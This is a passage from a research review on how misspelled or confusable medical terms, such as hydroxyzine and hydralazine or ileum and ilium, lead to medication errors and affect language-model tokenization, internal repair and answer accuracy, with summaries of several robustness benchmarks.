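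Morphine and hydromorphone have a spelling score of 76 but a sound score of only 36, so their combined score is 56, near the bottom of the moderate band. Mix-ups between them have still killed patients, and these errors continue despite efforts to make the names more distinct. Karet suggests that something other than the names may be partly responsible. Both drugs are opioids for severe pain, so an order for either one looks reasonable. Similarly, olanzapine and quetiapine, which score only 54, are both antipsychotics.

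*Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates* (Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that confusing names lead to errors. In the tests, 19 pharmacists and 18 pharmacy technicians saw or heard 77 drug names under conditions that made the names hard to see, hear or remember. They typed the name they thought they had perceived and picked it from a menu. Names that caused more mistakes in these tests also tended to have higher error rates in a national pharmacy chain (correlation 0.50), so the test results account for about a quarter of the variation in the real error rates.

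Lambert and colleagues tested names one at a time because a single name can be confused with several others. They note that people confuse hydroxyzine with hydralazine, Hydrocet, Thorazine and hydrochlorothiazide. A safeguard that checks only for confusion with hydralazine would miss the other three.

### What error reports show about harm

Kondrak and Dorr describe a patient who needed an injection of Narcan, which reverses opioid overdoses, but received Norcuron, which paralyses muscles, and went into cardiac arrest. The two names are four edits apart, further than hydroxyzine and hydralazine, so names separated by a large edit distance can still be confused.

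ISMP includes Narcan and Norcuron in its list of confused drug names, which it compiles from its safety newsletters and from the lists of names with recommended capitalization. The medical news site MDedge reported about 528 entries after one update, but each pair appears twice, so there were about 264 distinct pairs. The list doesn't show how often each mix-up happened or what harm it caused.

Some of the listed confusions are between products with the same name. One product called Dramamine contains dimenhydrinate and another contains ginger root. FDA's guidance describes a patient who took digoxin instead of diltiazem because companies in different countries sold both under the name Dilacor. Someone who spells "Dilacor" correctly can still get an answer about the wrong medicine if the system has no information about which country the bottle came from.

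Medication-error records mostly concern mistakes by doctors, nurses and pharmacists. They show that certain confusions can injure people, but not how often patients type the wrong name or how a chatbot responds when they do. Some of the causes don't apply to typed questions. For example, pharmacists have confused Avandia with Coumadin because of poor handwriting, but few people would type one for the other.

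Choosing from a menu is closer to what patients do when they accept an autocomplete suggestion. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?*, Bryony Dean Franklin, a professor of medication safety, suggests that electronic systems may have replaced old mix-ups with new ones. ISMP recommends that product searches require at least the first five letters of a name, so that fewer similar names appear together. Five letters are just enough to separate "hydro" from "hydra", but typing "hydro" would still bring up hydroxyzine, hydrochlorothiazide and hydromorphone together.

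ISMP also advises prescribers to write the medicine's purpose on the prescription. Patients can do the same in their questions. Adding "for my itching" to "How often can I take hydralazine?" hints that the patient may mean hydroxyzine.

### Capital letters as a warning

Many hospitals and software suppliers use "tall man" lettering, which prints similar drug names, such as hydroxyzine and hydralazine, with capitals where they differ. ISMP (2023) describes a rule for choosing the capitals. The writer capitalizes everything from the point where the names diverge, then returns the shared ending to lowercase. This gives hydrOXYzine and hydrALAzine, but the official FDA list has hydrALAZINE, with the shared ending still in capitals.

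The evidence that Tall Man capitals prevent errors is weak. AHRQ PSNet's *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors* summarizes a nine-year study of 42 US children's hospitals, which tracked 12 kinds of mix-up before and after the hospitals adopted the capitals. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the study's leader works, reported no apparent evidence that errors fell. ISMP acknowledges that the evidence is mixed, but it points to laboratory studies in which the capitals helped people tell names apart and argues that hospitals should use them without waiting for proof. In 2023 it was taking part in a four-year, FDA-funded study to determine whether the capitals prevent errors.

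Karet cites a review that found only a marginal benefit from capitalizing part of a drug's name, perhaps because the capitals help mainly people who know what they are for. Most patients don't know, so they might take "hydrALAZINE" in a chatbot's answer for a typing error. They would learn much more from "hydralazine, a blood pressure medicine".

### Body parts and conditions

POCA's databases and ISMP's list cover medicines, not body parts or diseases, but the same arithmetic works for any pair of words. Singh says a spelling corrector could dangerously swap the words in the first three pairs below, or hydroxyzine and hydralazine, although none of the test queries triggered such a swap.

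| Pair | Edit distance | Shared-pair score | BI-SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ileum / ilium | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ureter / urethra | 2 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| hypertension / hypotension | 2 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| hydroxyzine / hydralazine | 3 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

All three pairs are closer in edit distance than hydroxyzine and hydralazine, a pair that safety bodies already treat as hazardous. Two are also closer by BI-SIM, and ureter and urethra are about as close as the drug pair. A comparison by sound could not distinguish ileum from ilium for people who pronounce them identically.

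The ureter carries urine from a kidney to the bladder, and the urethra carries it out of the body. A small stone in a ureter often passes without surgery, but one stuck in the urethra can stop a person from urinating and need urgent treatment. A patient who hears "ureter" from a doctor and later types "urethra" could get frightening advice, and the opposite mistake could falsely reassure a patient.

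The prefixes "hypo" and "hyper" are two edits apart, and they create many pairs of names that are easy to confuse. For example, the usual first step for hypoglycemia (low blood sugar) is to eat or drink something sugary, which would make hyperglycemia (high blood sugar) worse.

The rest of the question is less helpful for spotting a mix-up between hypertension and hypotension than one between ileum and ilium, because people with high and low blood pressure ask about the same things, such as salt, dizziness and tablets. "How much salt should I eat with hypotension?" would be just as sensible if the person meant hypertension, but doctors often tell people with high blood pressure to cut down on salt and sometimes tell people with low blood pressure to eat more.

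## How language models read misspelled and unfamiliar medical words: experiments on the models themselves

A program called a tokenizer cuts the question into tokens from a fixed list, and the language model receives only their ID numbers. BI-SIM and POCA, by contrast, compare names letter by letter. The tokens and how the network processes them determine whether the model treats "hydroxazine" as hydroxyzine.

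### How a misspelling changes the tokens

A common word usually has its own token, but a misspelling breaks it into several. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), the tokenizer for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, keeps "doctor" whole but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) shows that dropping the p from "development" turns one token into "de", "vel" and "oment".

Drug names are rare in general text, so general tokenizers often split them even when they are spelled correctly. *MedEIR* (2025), which describes a search model for medical text, shows that the tokenizer of Jina, a general search model, splits amoxicillin into four pieces. In *CharacterBERT* (2020), El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues found that the general vocabulary of BERT, an older language model, splits paracetamol into four pieces, while a vocabulary learned from medical text has a single token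 for it.

In *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance*, Funnell, Petousis and colleagues (2026) show a model's actual output for a misspelled drug name. They used BioClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on hospital notes, to find drugs in death records. One record spelled the sedative flualprazolam without its second l.

| Text | Tokenizer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | GPT-2 | doctor |
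| doctro | GPT-2 | doct, ro |
| amoxicillin | Jina | am, ox, ici, llin |
| paracetamol | BERT | para, ce, tam, ol |
| fluaprazolam (for flualprazolam) | BioClinicalBERT | flu, ap, raz, ola, m |

With the missing l restored, the letters after "flu" are "alp", so the next piece could not be "ap". The same reasoning applies to two misspellings of amoxicillin in *An unsupervised and customizable misspelling generator for mining noisy health-related text sources*. "Amoxocillin" does not contain "ici" and "amoxicillan" does not contain "llin", so the tokenizer must split each differently from the correct name.

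A model can still interpret a word correctly when the word is split into odd fragments. BioClinicalBERT assigned a probability of 0.58 to the record involving a benzodiazepine, the drug family that includes flualprazolam. That was correct, and the person who labelled the record had missed it. But 0.58 is barely better than even, and the model's few errors on its test records included a failure to detect flualprazolam. Benamar et al. (2022), in *Evaluating Tokenizers Impact on OOVs Representation with Transformers Models*, concluded that the effect of a small misspelling is unpredictable, because similar misspellings change a model's internal representation of a word by different amounts.

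El Boukkouri and colleagues built a model that forms a single representation of each word from its letters instead of splitting the word into fragments. The model showed signs of handling misspellings better. Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, later adapted it to flag misspelled drug names.

### How a model recovers the intended word

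A parent might ask, "My son has an ear infection, how much amoxocillin can he have?" The fragments of "amoxocillin" still spell most of "amoxicillin", and the ear infection makes an antibiotic likely. A language model can combine these clues because it passes the tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and neurons transform the information at each position.

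In most chatbots, the attention heads carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the parent mentions the ear infection after the drug name, that mention can't change how the model represents the name at that position, though it can still influence the answer.

Splitting words into smaller pieces seems to do limited damage by itself. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that chat models still perform well on text split into single characters, and examines how models rebuild the words internally. Every letter in those tests is correct, whereas a misspelling also introduces a wrong letter or drops a correct one.

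Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, separated the two effects. They gave models a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". They kept only the definitions that each model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words. "Young" might become "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". For comparison, they also split the correctly spelled "young" into "y" and "oung".

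Tsuji and colleagues took each neuron's average activity on the misspelled text and subtracted its activity on the clean or the split text, whichever was higher. They labelled the 0.5% of neurons with the largest difference "typo neurons". They then switched these off in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model and, as a control, switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Gemma 2 model | Neurons switched off | Accuracy, clean text | Accuracy, one typo |
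|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | None | 100% | 86% |
| | Random | 98% | 87% |
| | Typo neurons | 84% | 73% |
| 9 billion | None | 100% | 93% |
| | Random | 99% | 96% |
| | Typo neurons | 93% | 90% |
| 27 billion | None | 100% | 95% |
| | Random | 98% | 94% |
| | Typo neurons | 96% | 91% |

Switching off the typo neurons reduced performance more than switching off random ones, but it did so about as much on clean text as on misspelled text. Relative to the random control, the smallest model lost 14 points on both kinds of text, the middle one lost 6 on both, and the largest lost 2 on clean text and 3 on misspelled text. These neurons therefore don't seem to be dedicated to correcting spelling. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the neurons also process grammar and word structure more generally, and acknowledge that their method can't separate neurons that repair a typo from neurons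 that the typo disrupts.

The location of the typo neurons gives a better hint of how models repair typos. All the models tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, had many of these neurons in their middle layers, where earlier research suggests that networks combine information from the wider text. When Gemma 2 got a word right despite a typo, more of them were active between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. The attention heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention widely instead of concentrating on particular tokens. Both findings fit the idea that models use context for much of the repair.

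Nearly all the typos in this experiment were nonwords, so the experiment doesn't show how well models recover from real-word errors such as "ilium" for "ileum".

A model can also repair text by writing out a corrected version before it answers. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) added stray characters to school maths problems and checked whether Qwen3-30B did this. When instructed to remove the stray characters, the model included a rewrite in 99.5% of its responses. That figure includes rewrites that had errors or left out information. If a user asking a health question can see the rewrite, even a wrong one could alert them that the model misread the question.

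### Drug names that do not exist

A model can skip finding the real term behind a misspelled drug name, because the name often indicates the type of drug. The World Health Organization standardizes many of the word parts, often endings, that mark drug types. For example, "-cillin" marks a penicillin-type antibiotic.

In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on these parts. They took a list of 655 such parts published by the American Medical Association and used three names for each. The first was a real drug, such as ampicillin. The second was a fake drug, such as "dimicillin", which kept the real ending but had an invented stem, the part of the name specific to one drug. The third was a nonsense word, such as "dimiglimto", with both parts invented. They searched Google to confirm that none of the fake drugs existed.

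Ten models answered a multiple-choice question and an open question about the names. They included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and several small models trained for medicine. The multiple-choice question took the form "What is dimicillin?", and the options were the definition of the drug class that the name's ending indicates, definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The open question asked whether the drug was effective for a condition. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each reply treated the drug as real, and it agreed with human annotators on 92% of 300 replies.

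The models did well on real drugs. Given fake drug names, they favoured the definition that matched the name's ending, or treated the drug as real, more often than they did with nonsense words. In the multiple-choice test, the effect was stronger in larger models, probably because they have learned the endings better. In the open question, two medical models, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT, often accepted real, fake and nonsense names alike as real drugs. Models could also mistake "tablecillin", which combines an everyday word with a drug ending, for a medicine.

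The replies gave users little warning that a drug might be fake. When Gemini 3 accepted a fake drug as real, it expressed uncertainty in only 1.8% of replies, compared with 5.0% for real drugs. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, hedged more often, but at almost the same rate for fake drugs (27.1%) as for real ones (28.3%), so its hedging didn't help users tell them apart.

Mo and colleagues also checked the claims in 70 replies that had accepted a fake drug as real. About 79% of the replies contained facts about real drugs, often because the model presented the invented name as another name for a real one. Matching a name to a real drug is the right response to a misspelling if the model picks the right drug. But 47% of the replies mixed real facts with fabricated ones.

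Language models may mistake an unfamiliar name for a drug even when it lacks a standard drug-name ending. Mo and colleagues cite a study by Henry and colleagues in which language models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for medicines.

### Separating the stem from the ending

A model could answer correctly about a real drug by using the ending of its name or information about that particular drug. To tell these apart, Mo and colleagues replaced the stem, the ending or both, and recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct definition. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

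| Name | Stem | Ending | Probability of the correct definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ampicillin | Real | Real | 0.90 |
| dimicillin | Invented | Real | 0.70 |
| ampiglimto | Real | Invented | 0.20 |
| dimiglimto | Invented | Invented | 0.10 |

The affix score is the share of the model's response to the full name that the ending produces alone:

affix score = (P(invented stem, real ending) − P(both invented)) / (P(both real) − P(both invented))

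The real ending's score is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.75. The real stem's score is (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 0.125. The remaining 0.125 is the holistic score, the part of the response that appears only when the real stem and ending occur together. Mo and colleagues averaged each score over ten sets of invented parts.

They then sorted 653 real drugs by whichever score was highest, counting a drug as mixed if no score led by at least 0.1. If the real name did not reliably beat the fully invented one by more than 0.1, the drug went into a "no signal" group. For the open question, they used the probability of answering "yes" instead of the probability of the correct definition.

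| Category | Olmo 3, choice | Olmo 3, open | Qwen2.5, choice | Qwen2.5, open | Meditron3, choice | Meditron3, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 120 | 80 | 206 | 110 | 204 | 39 |
| Whole name | 115 | 172 | 157 | 187 | 152 | 97 |
| Stem | 11 | 34 | 9 | 60 | 9 | 23 |
| Mixed | 23 | 33 | 31 | 38 | 46 | 20 |
| No signal | 384 | 334 | 250 | 258 | 242 | 474 |

Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) interprets the large "no signal" group as drugs for which Olmo 3's answers showed no real sign of knowledge. This fits the multiple-choice results, where Olmo 3 favoured the right definition for these drugs only 24% of the time, about chance for four options. It fits the open-question results less well, because a "yes" measures acceptance more than knowledge. Meditron3, for example, has 474 drugs in the group mainly because it answered "yes" to almost anything.

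The ending mattered more when the model had to pick a drug class than when it had to judge a treatment. It also mattered somewhat more for drugs that appeared rarely in Olmo 3's training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.21), and the open question showed no significant correlation.

Relying on the ending of a drug name can lead a model to describe the wrong kind of drug, even when the name is spelled correctly. When asked whether antazoline, an antihistamine, helps with allergic conjunctivitis, Olmo 3 described a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. Antazoline's affix score in Olmo 3 was 2.27. A score above 1 means that the model gave invented names with the same ending a higher probability than the real drug.

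A model's explanation of its answer rarely reveals the shortcut. For 70 real drugs in the "ending" group, Olmo 3 chose the right definition 56 times, and three of its explanations mentioned the ending. Meditron3 chose the right definition 65 times, and one of its explanations mentioned the ending.

### Where in the network the ending takes effect

Mo and colleagues located the effect by running a model on "dimiglimto" but replacing its internal state at one layer and one token with the state from a run on "dimicillin". If the probability of the antibiotic definition rose, the state at that layer and token carried information from the ending.

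In Olmo 3, which has 32 layers, the effect was strongest at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10. In later layers it moved to the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. Transplanting information from a real stem had much less effect. Qwen2.5 showed a similar pattern.

Pushing Olmo 3's internal state at layer 8 in one direction switched the answer from the drug definition to "non-existent drug" in 84% of the cases that had strongly favoured the definition. Pushing it in the other direction caused the opposite switch in 76% of the cases that had strongly favoured "non-existent drug". This is good evidence that the model uses this information and doesn't merely contain it.

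Mo and colleagues found no significant link between the shortcut and whether the tokenizer keeps the ending in one piece. The Jina tokenizer splits amoxicillin partway through "-cillin", but a model may still be able to assemble the ending from its parts.

### What this may mean for misspelled drug names

Mo and colleagues did not test misspellings, so what follows is an inference. A misspelling such as "amoxocillin" changes the stem but leaves the ending intact, so a model that fails to connect it with amoxicillin may still produce a fluent answer about penicillin-type antibiotics. The allergy warning would probably be right, but the dose could belong to another drug. The risk is greater when two drugs share an ending, as diazepam and oxazepam do, because only the stem distinguishes them.

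An error in the ending can instead point to another drug class. Famotidine, which reduces stomach acid, ends in "-tidine". Misspelling it "famotadine" gives it the ending of loratadine, an allergy medicine, so a model that relied on the ending might describe an antihistamine. "Amoxicillan" looks less risky because "-cillan" doesn't indicate any other class and the rest of the name is intact.

These examples probably overstate the danger of a single typo. Mo and colleagues replaced whole stems and endings, while "famotadine" keeps nine of its ten letters and may lead a model directly to famotidine. The multiple-choice test also listed the matching drug class among the options, which patients' questions don't do. When Mo and colleagues repeated the analysis starting from names with invented stems, between 23% and 33% of the names, depending on the model, kept a reliable signal in the multiple-choice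 test, and none did in the open question.

The affix scores and the experiments inside the network come from models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. Larger models may still have the problem. In Tsuji and colleagues' experiment, larger models handled typos better, but in the multiple-choice test, larger models were more strongly influenced by the endings of fake drug names.

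When Mo and colleagues told the models to think through the evidence step by step before answering, the models generally accepted fewer fake and nonsense names, but they also rejected real drugs slightly more often. Saying that a drug doesn't exist is not much use to someone who has misspelled a real one. "Did you mean amoxicillin?" would be better, although replies that only suggested a misspelling were put in the same category in the open test as replies that called the drug fictional.

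## Tests of answer accuracy on misspelled questions

To measure how much misspellings affect accuracy, researchers take questions with known answers, add errors and count how many answers a system still gets right. The results depend heavily on how they add the errors, because most methods turn "ileum" into something like "ilrum" and hardly ever into "ilium", which is a different body part.

### How researchers misspell test questions

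The simplest way to misspell test questions is random editing, in which a program inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps letters. Almost all the results are nonwords. Replacing one letter of "ileum" can give 125 strings, only two of which are other common medical words: "ilium", the hip bone, and "ileus", a condition in which the bowel stops moving its contents.

Early medical tests created misspellings by altering characters. *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021) includes hospital notes altered to contain errors such as "pacemkaer" and "metastasos". *RAmBLA* (2024) replaced random characters in yes-or-no questions about medical research. The 2021 paper concluded that the models of the time were not robust to noisy text, but *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024) found that newer, text-generating models handled common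 errors fairly well.

A more realistic program replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, as in "tabkets" for "tablets". This method can't turn "ileum" into "ilium" or "ileus", because i is not next to e and s is not next to m. Someone who types "ilium" for "ileum" usually has the wrong word in mind, and simulated typing slips don't reproduce that kind of error.

Homophone lookup replaces a word with one that sounds the same, taken from a list or an online dictionary. The result is normally a real word, but the question's meaning changes only if the replaced word matters and the new one makes sense in its place.

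Other programs use look-alike characters. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes an IBM tool with 68 ways of altering test text, one of which replaces the Latin letter "a" with an identical-looking Cyrillic one. The model receives different tokens, but the question stays the same for a human reader, so the swap doesn't test confusion between names like Iodine and Lodine.

Researchers can also ask a language model to write the errors. In 2025, Kumar, Reddy and Reddy, in *Evaluating Robustness in LLM-based Medical Chatbots*, asked GPT-4o for sound-alike spellings of ordinary words and for ten realistic misspellings of each medical term. Their instructions neither requested nor ruled out misspellings that form another medical term, so the test could contain some without anyone having labelled them. They also used random edits and neighbouring keys. These are some of their versions of "What are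 risk factors for diseases of the ear":

| Method | Altered question |
|---|---|
| Added letters | What arze grisk fakctors jfor diseasaes of thqe ear |
| Neighbouring keys | Whst ars risk factord fir diseqses pf fhe eqr |
| Swapped letters | What are irsk afctors ofr diseases fo hte era |
| Sound-alikes by GPT-4o | What are risc fakturz for dizeez of the ear |
| Misspelled medical term by GPT-4o | What are risk factors for diseasess of the ear |

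In the third version, swapping two letters turns "ear" into "era", so the question appears to be about the diseases of a historical period, but the test treats this version the same as the other four.

### Who decides the right answer

Testers usually don't recheck a question after altering it, and they still score the original answer as correct. This is reasonable for the "era" question, since a health chatbot can guess what the user means, but less reasonable when "hydroxyzine" has become "hydralazine", since most people who type "hydralazine" mean that drug.

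Researchers normally assume that the spelling errors they test are harmless. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) defines natural robustness as stability under benign changes to the input. It groups typos with synonyms and negations as changes to individual words, although adding "not" to a question changes its meaning.

Tran tested the assumption that the changes preserve meaning by using another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge whether each altered text still meant the same. For changes to words, such as typos, synonyms and missing spaces, the model rated the meaning as unchanged 74% of the time. This figure is rough because the check used only six sample texts. Tran's catalogue lists replacing "their" with "there" as a change that preserves meaning, but Tran also warns there that a model may interpret the wrong word literally.

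### Typos, homophones and missing words

Joshi and four co-authors compared the effects of typos, homophones and missing words in health-related text on language models. The models sorted tweets into two emotional categories, sorted medical abstracts into three disease categories, and answered questions about a medical note. Each test used 1,000 samples, and the prompts for the models that generate text included five worked examples.

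The article gives no version numbers for the models, which it calls GPT, BlueBERT and Llama, so the results can't be tied to a particular version of ChatGPT. BlueBERT is an older kind of model that can sort text but doesn't write answers, so only GPT and Llama did the third task. According to the preprint record (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), the journal received the paper in September 2025 and accepted it in January 2026, so the models date from January 2026 at the latest.

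The three error levels were 10%, 30% and 50% for typos and missing words, and 10%, 20% and 30% for homophones. The article describes the typo levels as shares of characters in one place and of words in another. In each word chosen for a typo, the program changed 20% to 50% of the letters, which would be two to five letters of "hydralazine". These levels are much higher than the roughly 2% of words that people misspelled in their questions to the National Library of Medicine.

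Joshi reports 270 comparisons between a score on damaged text and the score on the original. The score rose in 38 of them (14.1%). It fell by less than 5% of its original value in 113 (41.9%), which Joshi calls stable. It fell by between 5% and 50% in 104 (38.5%), and by more than half in 15 (5.6%), which Joshi calls catastrophic.

The 270 comparisons are not 270 separate tests. Eight pairings of a model with a task, three kinds of damage and three levels make 72 situations, and Joshi scored each one with three or four measures. The breakdown by kind of damage counts each situation once:

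| Damage | Improved | Stable | Decreased | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Missing words reduced performance the most in all three tasks. The overall difference between typos and homophones was not statistically significant, but homophones reduced performance more than typos in the question-answering task and less in the two sorting tasks. The comparison is somewhat uneven because missing words were tested at levels up to 50%, and homophones only up to 30%.

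Of the 15 catastrophic comparisons, 12 came from sorting tweets, three from sorting abstracts, and none from answering questions. GPT accounted for 12 of the 15. The worst results therefore came from tasks that have little to do with a patient asking a chatbot about a medicine.

The homophones were mostly harmless too. The program used the first match from Datamuse, an online word-finding service. One sample question begins "How deed voxelotor affect" and has "inn" for "in", but the program didn't change the two terms that matter, voxelotor (a sickle cell drug) and scleral icterus (yellowing of the whites of the eyes). Joshi also mentions "decease" for "disease", but most readers would immediately know which word was meant.

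This method could produce a meaning-changing error only if the text contained a word like "ileum" and the service listed "ilium" first. The program also discarded any text that it couldn't damage at every level, which probably favoured texts full of everyday words with homophones. The absence of catastrophic drops is therefore weak evidence about how models handle errors like "ilium", though it is good evidence that they can understand text despite errors like "deed" and "inn".

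The test with missing words may be a closer comparison for misspellings that change a question's meaning. Its sample question lost the word "icterus", so the model had no information about what had happened to the patient's eyes. Typing "ilium" for "ileum" also removes the word that the answer depends on, but it puts a plausible wrong word in its place instead of the obvious gap that a missing word often leaves.

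### Scoring answers by similarity

For the question-answering task, Joshi used ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words, to measure how closely a model's answer resembled a reference answer. Two other similarity scores showed similar patterns.

Word overlap is a poor way to detect the wrong drug. Suppose the reference answer is "Take hydroxyzine 25 mg at night for itching", and use the simplest version of the score, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

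| Answer | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take hydralazine 25 mg at night for itching | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| Hydroxyzine, one 25 mg tablet before bed | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |

The first answer names a blood pressure drug and the second is correct, but the first gets more than twice the score.

GPT's scores also look odd, because damaging the text raised them in 15 of 27 question-answering comparisons and lowered them by at least 5% in 11. It is more likely that GPT's wording changed and happened to overlap more with the reference than that GPT understood the damaged questions better.

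Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, tested 13 models on health questions in 15 languages, using material from the National Library of Medicine's patient website and from FDA documents. Misspelled medical terms were one of five kinds of noise. The others mixed languages, added distracting medical text, used confusing abbreviations or combined all of these. They scored each answer to an altered question by its similarity to the same model's answer to the original, which doesn't show whether either answer was correct.

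A model that gives the same wrong answer twice scores very well on this measure. Smaller models had the lowest scores, while GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest. But Ghosh and colleagues report the average over all five kinds of noise, so the ranking could depend more on how the models handle distracting text than on how they handle misspellings.

### When the error hits a medical term

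A typo in "the" rarely matters, so averaging over all words understates the effect of a typo in a drug name. Joshi found that answers generally resembled the reference less as more of the misspelled words were medical, although the pattern was uneven. Inspection of individual abstracts also suggested that errors in key medical terms lowered performance, while errors in words like "in" and "off" made almost no difference.

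One of Joshi's examples shows how an error in a key term can also raise the score. The dataset labels an abstract about gallbladder cancer "digestive system disease". The model first classified it as "neoplasm" (a tumour), which counted as wrong. After the program misspelled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model chose the dataset's label. Joshi suggests that the misspelling removed a distraction. But the abstract is about cancer, and a chatbot that missed the word would not serve a patient better.

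Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (October 2026) measured errors in medical terms separately in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*. They built a system that answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, turns each question into a database query, and the database returns the matching trials. The researchers reworded the questions in five ways and kept the original answers.

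| Change | Questions | Right before | Right after | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lower case | 300 | 62.0% | 61.7% | −0.3 |
| Brand name for generic name | 86 | 61.6% | 61.6% | 0.0 |
| Abbreviated disease name | 76 | 59.2% | 60.5% | +1.3 |
| Shorthand for drug class | 81 | 67.9% | 67.9% | 0.0 |
| One typing error in a clinical term | 187 | 61.0% | 55.1% | −5.9 |

A single typing error lowered the system's accuracy by 5.9 points, while no other change lowered it by more than 0.3. The number of right answers fell from 114 to 103, a net loss of about one in ten. This result comes from a single run, and the errors may have made more than 11 right answers wrong while correcting a few others.

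The system's design helps explain the gap. Its list of aliases can match a brand name or an abbreviation to an entry in the table, but it can't include every misspelling. If no alias fits, the system looks for a similar name in the table. If the final query finds no trials, the system does not widen the search. A chatbot that answers from its training tolerates misspellings better, so the 5.9-point gap may not apply to chatbots.

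Roy Choudhury and colleagues describe all five changes as preserving a question's meaning, but a typing error could change it. Many of the drugs in the table block one of two proteins, PD-1 or PD-L1. If an error dropped the L from "PD-L1", the question would be about a different class of drug, but the test would still expect the PD-L1 trials. The system does guard against this problem for trial names by accepting only exact spellings, because the names of two studies can differ by one character.

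### Homophones in multiple-choice questions

Another study seems to show that homophone errors hardly affect answer accuracy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (October 2026) tested 11 models on 384 general multiple-choice questions. People often type Japanese, like Chinese, by sound and then choose the written form, so a wrong choice still gives a real word.

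| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.609 |
| Homophones | 0.605 |
| Two keys swapped | 0.562 |
| One key replaced | 0.542 |

Homophones lowered average accuracy by 0.004, or between one and two questions out of 384 for each model. Swapped and replaced keys lowered it by more than ten times as much, because the software often converted the mistyped sounds into nonsense.

Some of the homophones changed a word's meaning completely. A question about which Nintendo console currently has an eight-button controller began "2024 original sin" instead of "as of 2024", because both phrases contain a word pronounced *genzai*. In a question about statistics, "regression" became "session period". The models could often answer anyway, probably because the rest of the question made the subject clear. "Original sin" makes no sense in a question about games consoles, so the error didn't create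 a sensible alternative question.

The multiple-choice format also made the misspelled questions easier to answer. The researchers altered only the question and left the four possible answers intact. If the question is which food is best for an inflamed "ilium" (a hip bone) and all four options are diets for bowel disease, the options show that "ileum" (part of the small intestine) was meant. Patients don't supply a list of answers, so their questions lack this clue.

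General tests of typos in English give mixed results. *LANTERN* (2026) found that the accuracy of small open models fell steadily as typos became more common on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but showed no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. *LANTERN* attributes the lack of a trend to the difficulty of the GPQA questions. If small models were already guessing at many of them, typos could not have lowered their accuracy much.

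### Systems that decline to answer

Kumar and colleagues tested their chatbot, which is closer to what a patient might use. It helps community health workers in India, who ask mainly about pregnancy and child health. It searches government training manuals and answers only if the retrieved pages contain the answer. Otherwise it replies that it has no answer and invites the user to rephrase. The researchers wrote 509 questions and produced 48,828 altered versions, some with a few wrong words and some with almost every word wrong.

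The spelling errors lowered the share of questions with the right page among the top five search results by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the search method. Sound-alike spellings lowered it most. The five language models that Kumar and colleagues tested then declined to answer 12% to 17% more often than with the original questions. For GPT-4o mini, the increase was 27% with sound-alikes but only 9% with misspelled medical terms. The medical-term test altered one term at a time, while the sound-alike test could alter most of the sentence, so this difference doesn't show that medical terms matter less.

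When the chatbot did answer, the quality barely changed. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with one written by the researchers. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.73 on both the original and the altered questions, and the averages of the other four models fell by 0.02 or 0.03. But these averages exclude the questions that the chatbot declined to answer, which are probably the ones that the misspellings damaged most.

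Declining to answer is a fairly safe way to fail, because the user knows to try again. A chatbot can decline when a garbled word keeps its search from finding anything useful. It would be less likely to decline when someone types "ilium" (a hip bone) instead of "ileum" (part of the small intestine), because the search could find a good page about the hip.

Kumar and colleagues also made 1,026 recordings of health workers speaking questions in Hindi. The speech recognition software turned colostrum, the first breast milk, into "chlorostem", and asphyxia, a lack of oxygen, into "X physia". The researchers say that such errors completely change the meaning of a question. Neither is a real medical term, though, so these errors make the question unclear more than they turn it into a different one. The models declined to answer 4% to 8% more often with the transcribed questions.

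### How an average can hide a changed drug name

Average accuracy can stay stable even when spelling errors change many answers. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in multiple-choice science questions left every model's average accuracy almost the same. About 50 answers changed for each model, but roughly as many became correct as became incorrect.

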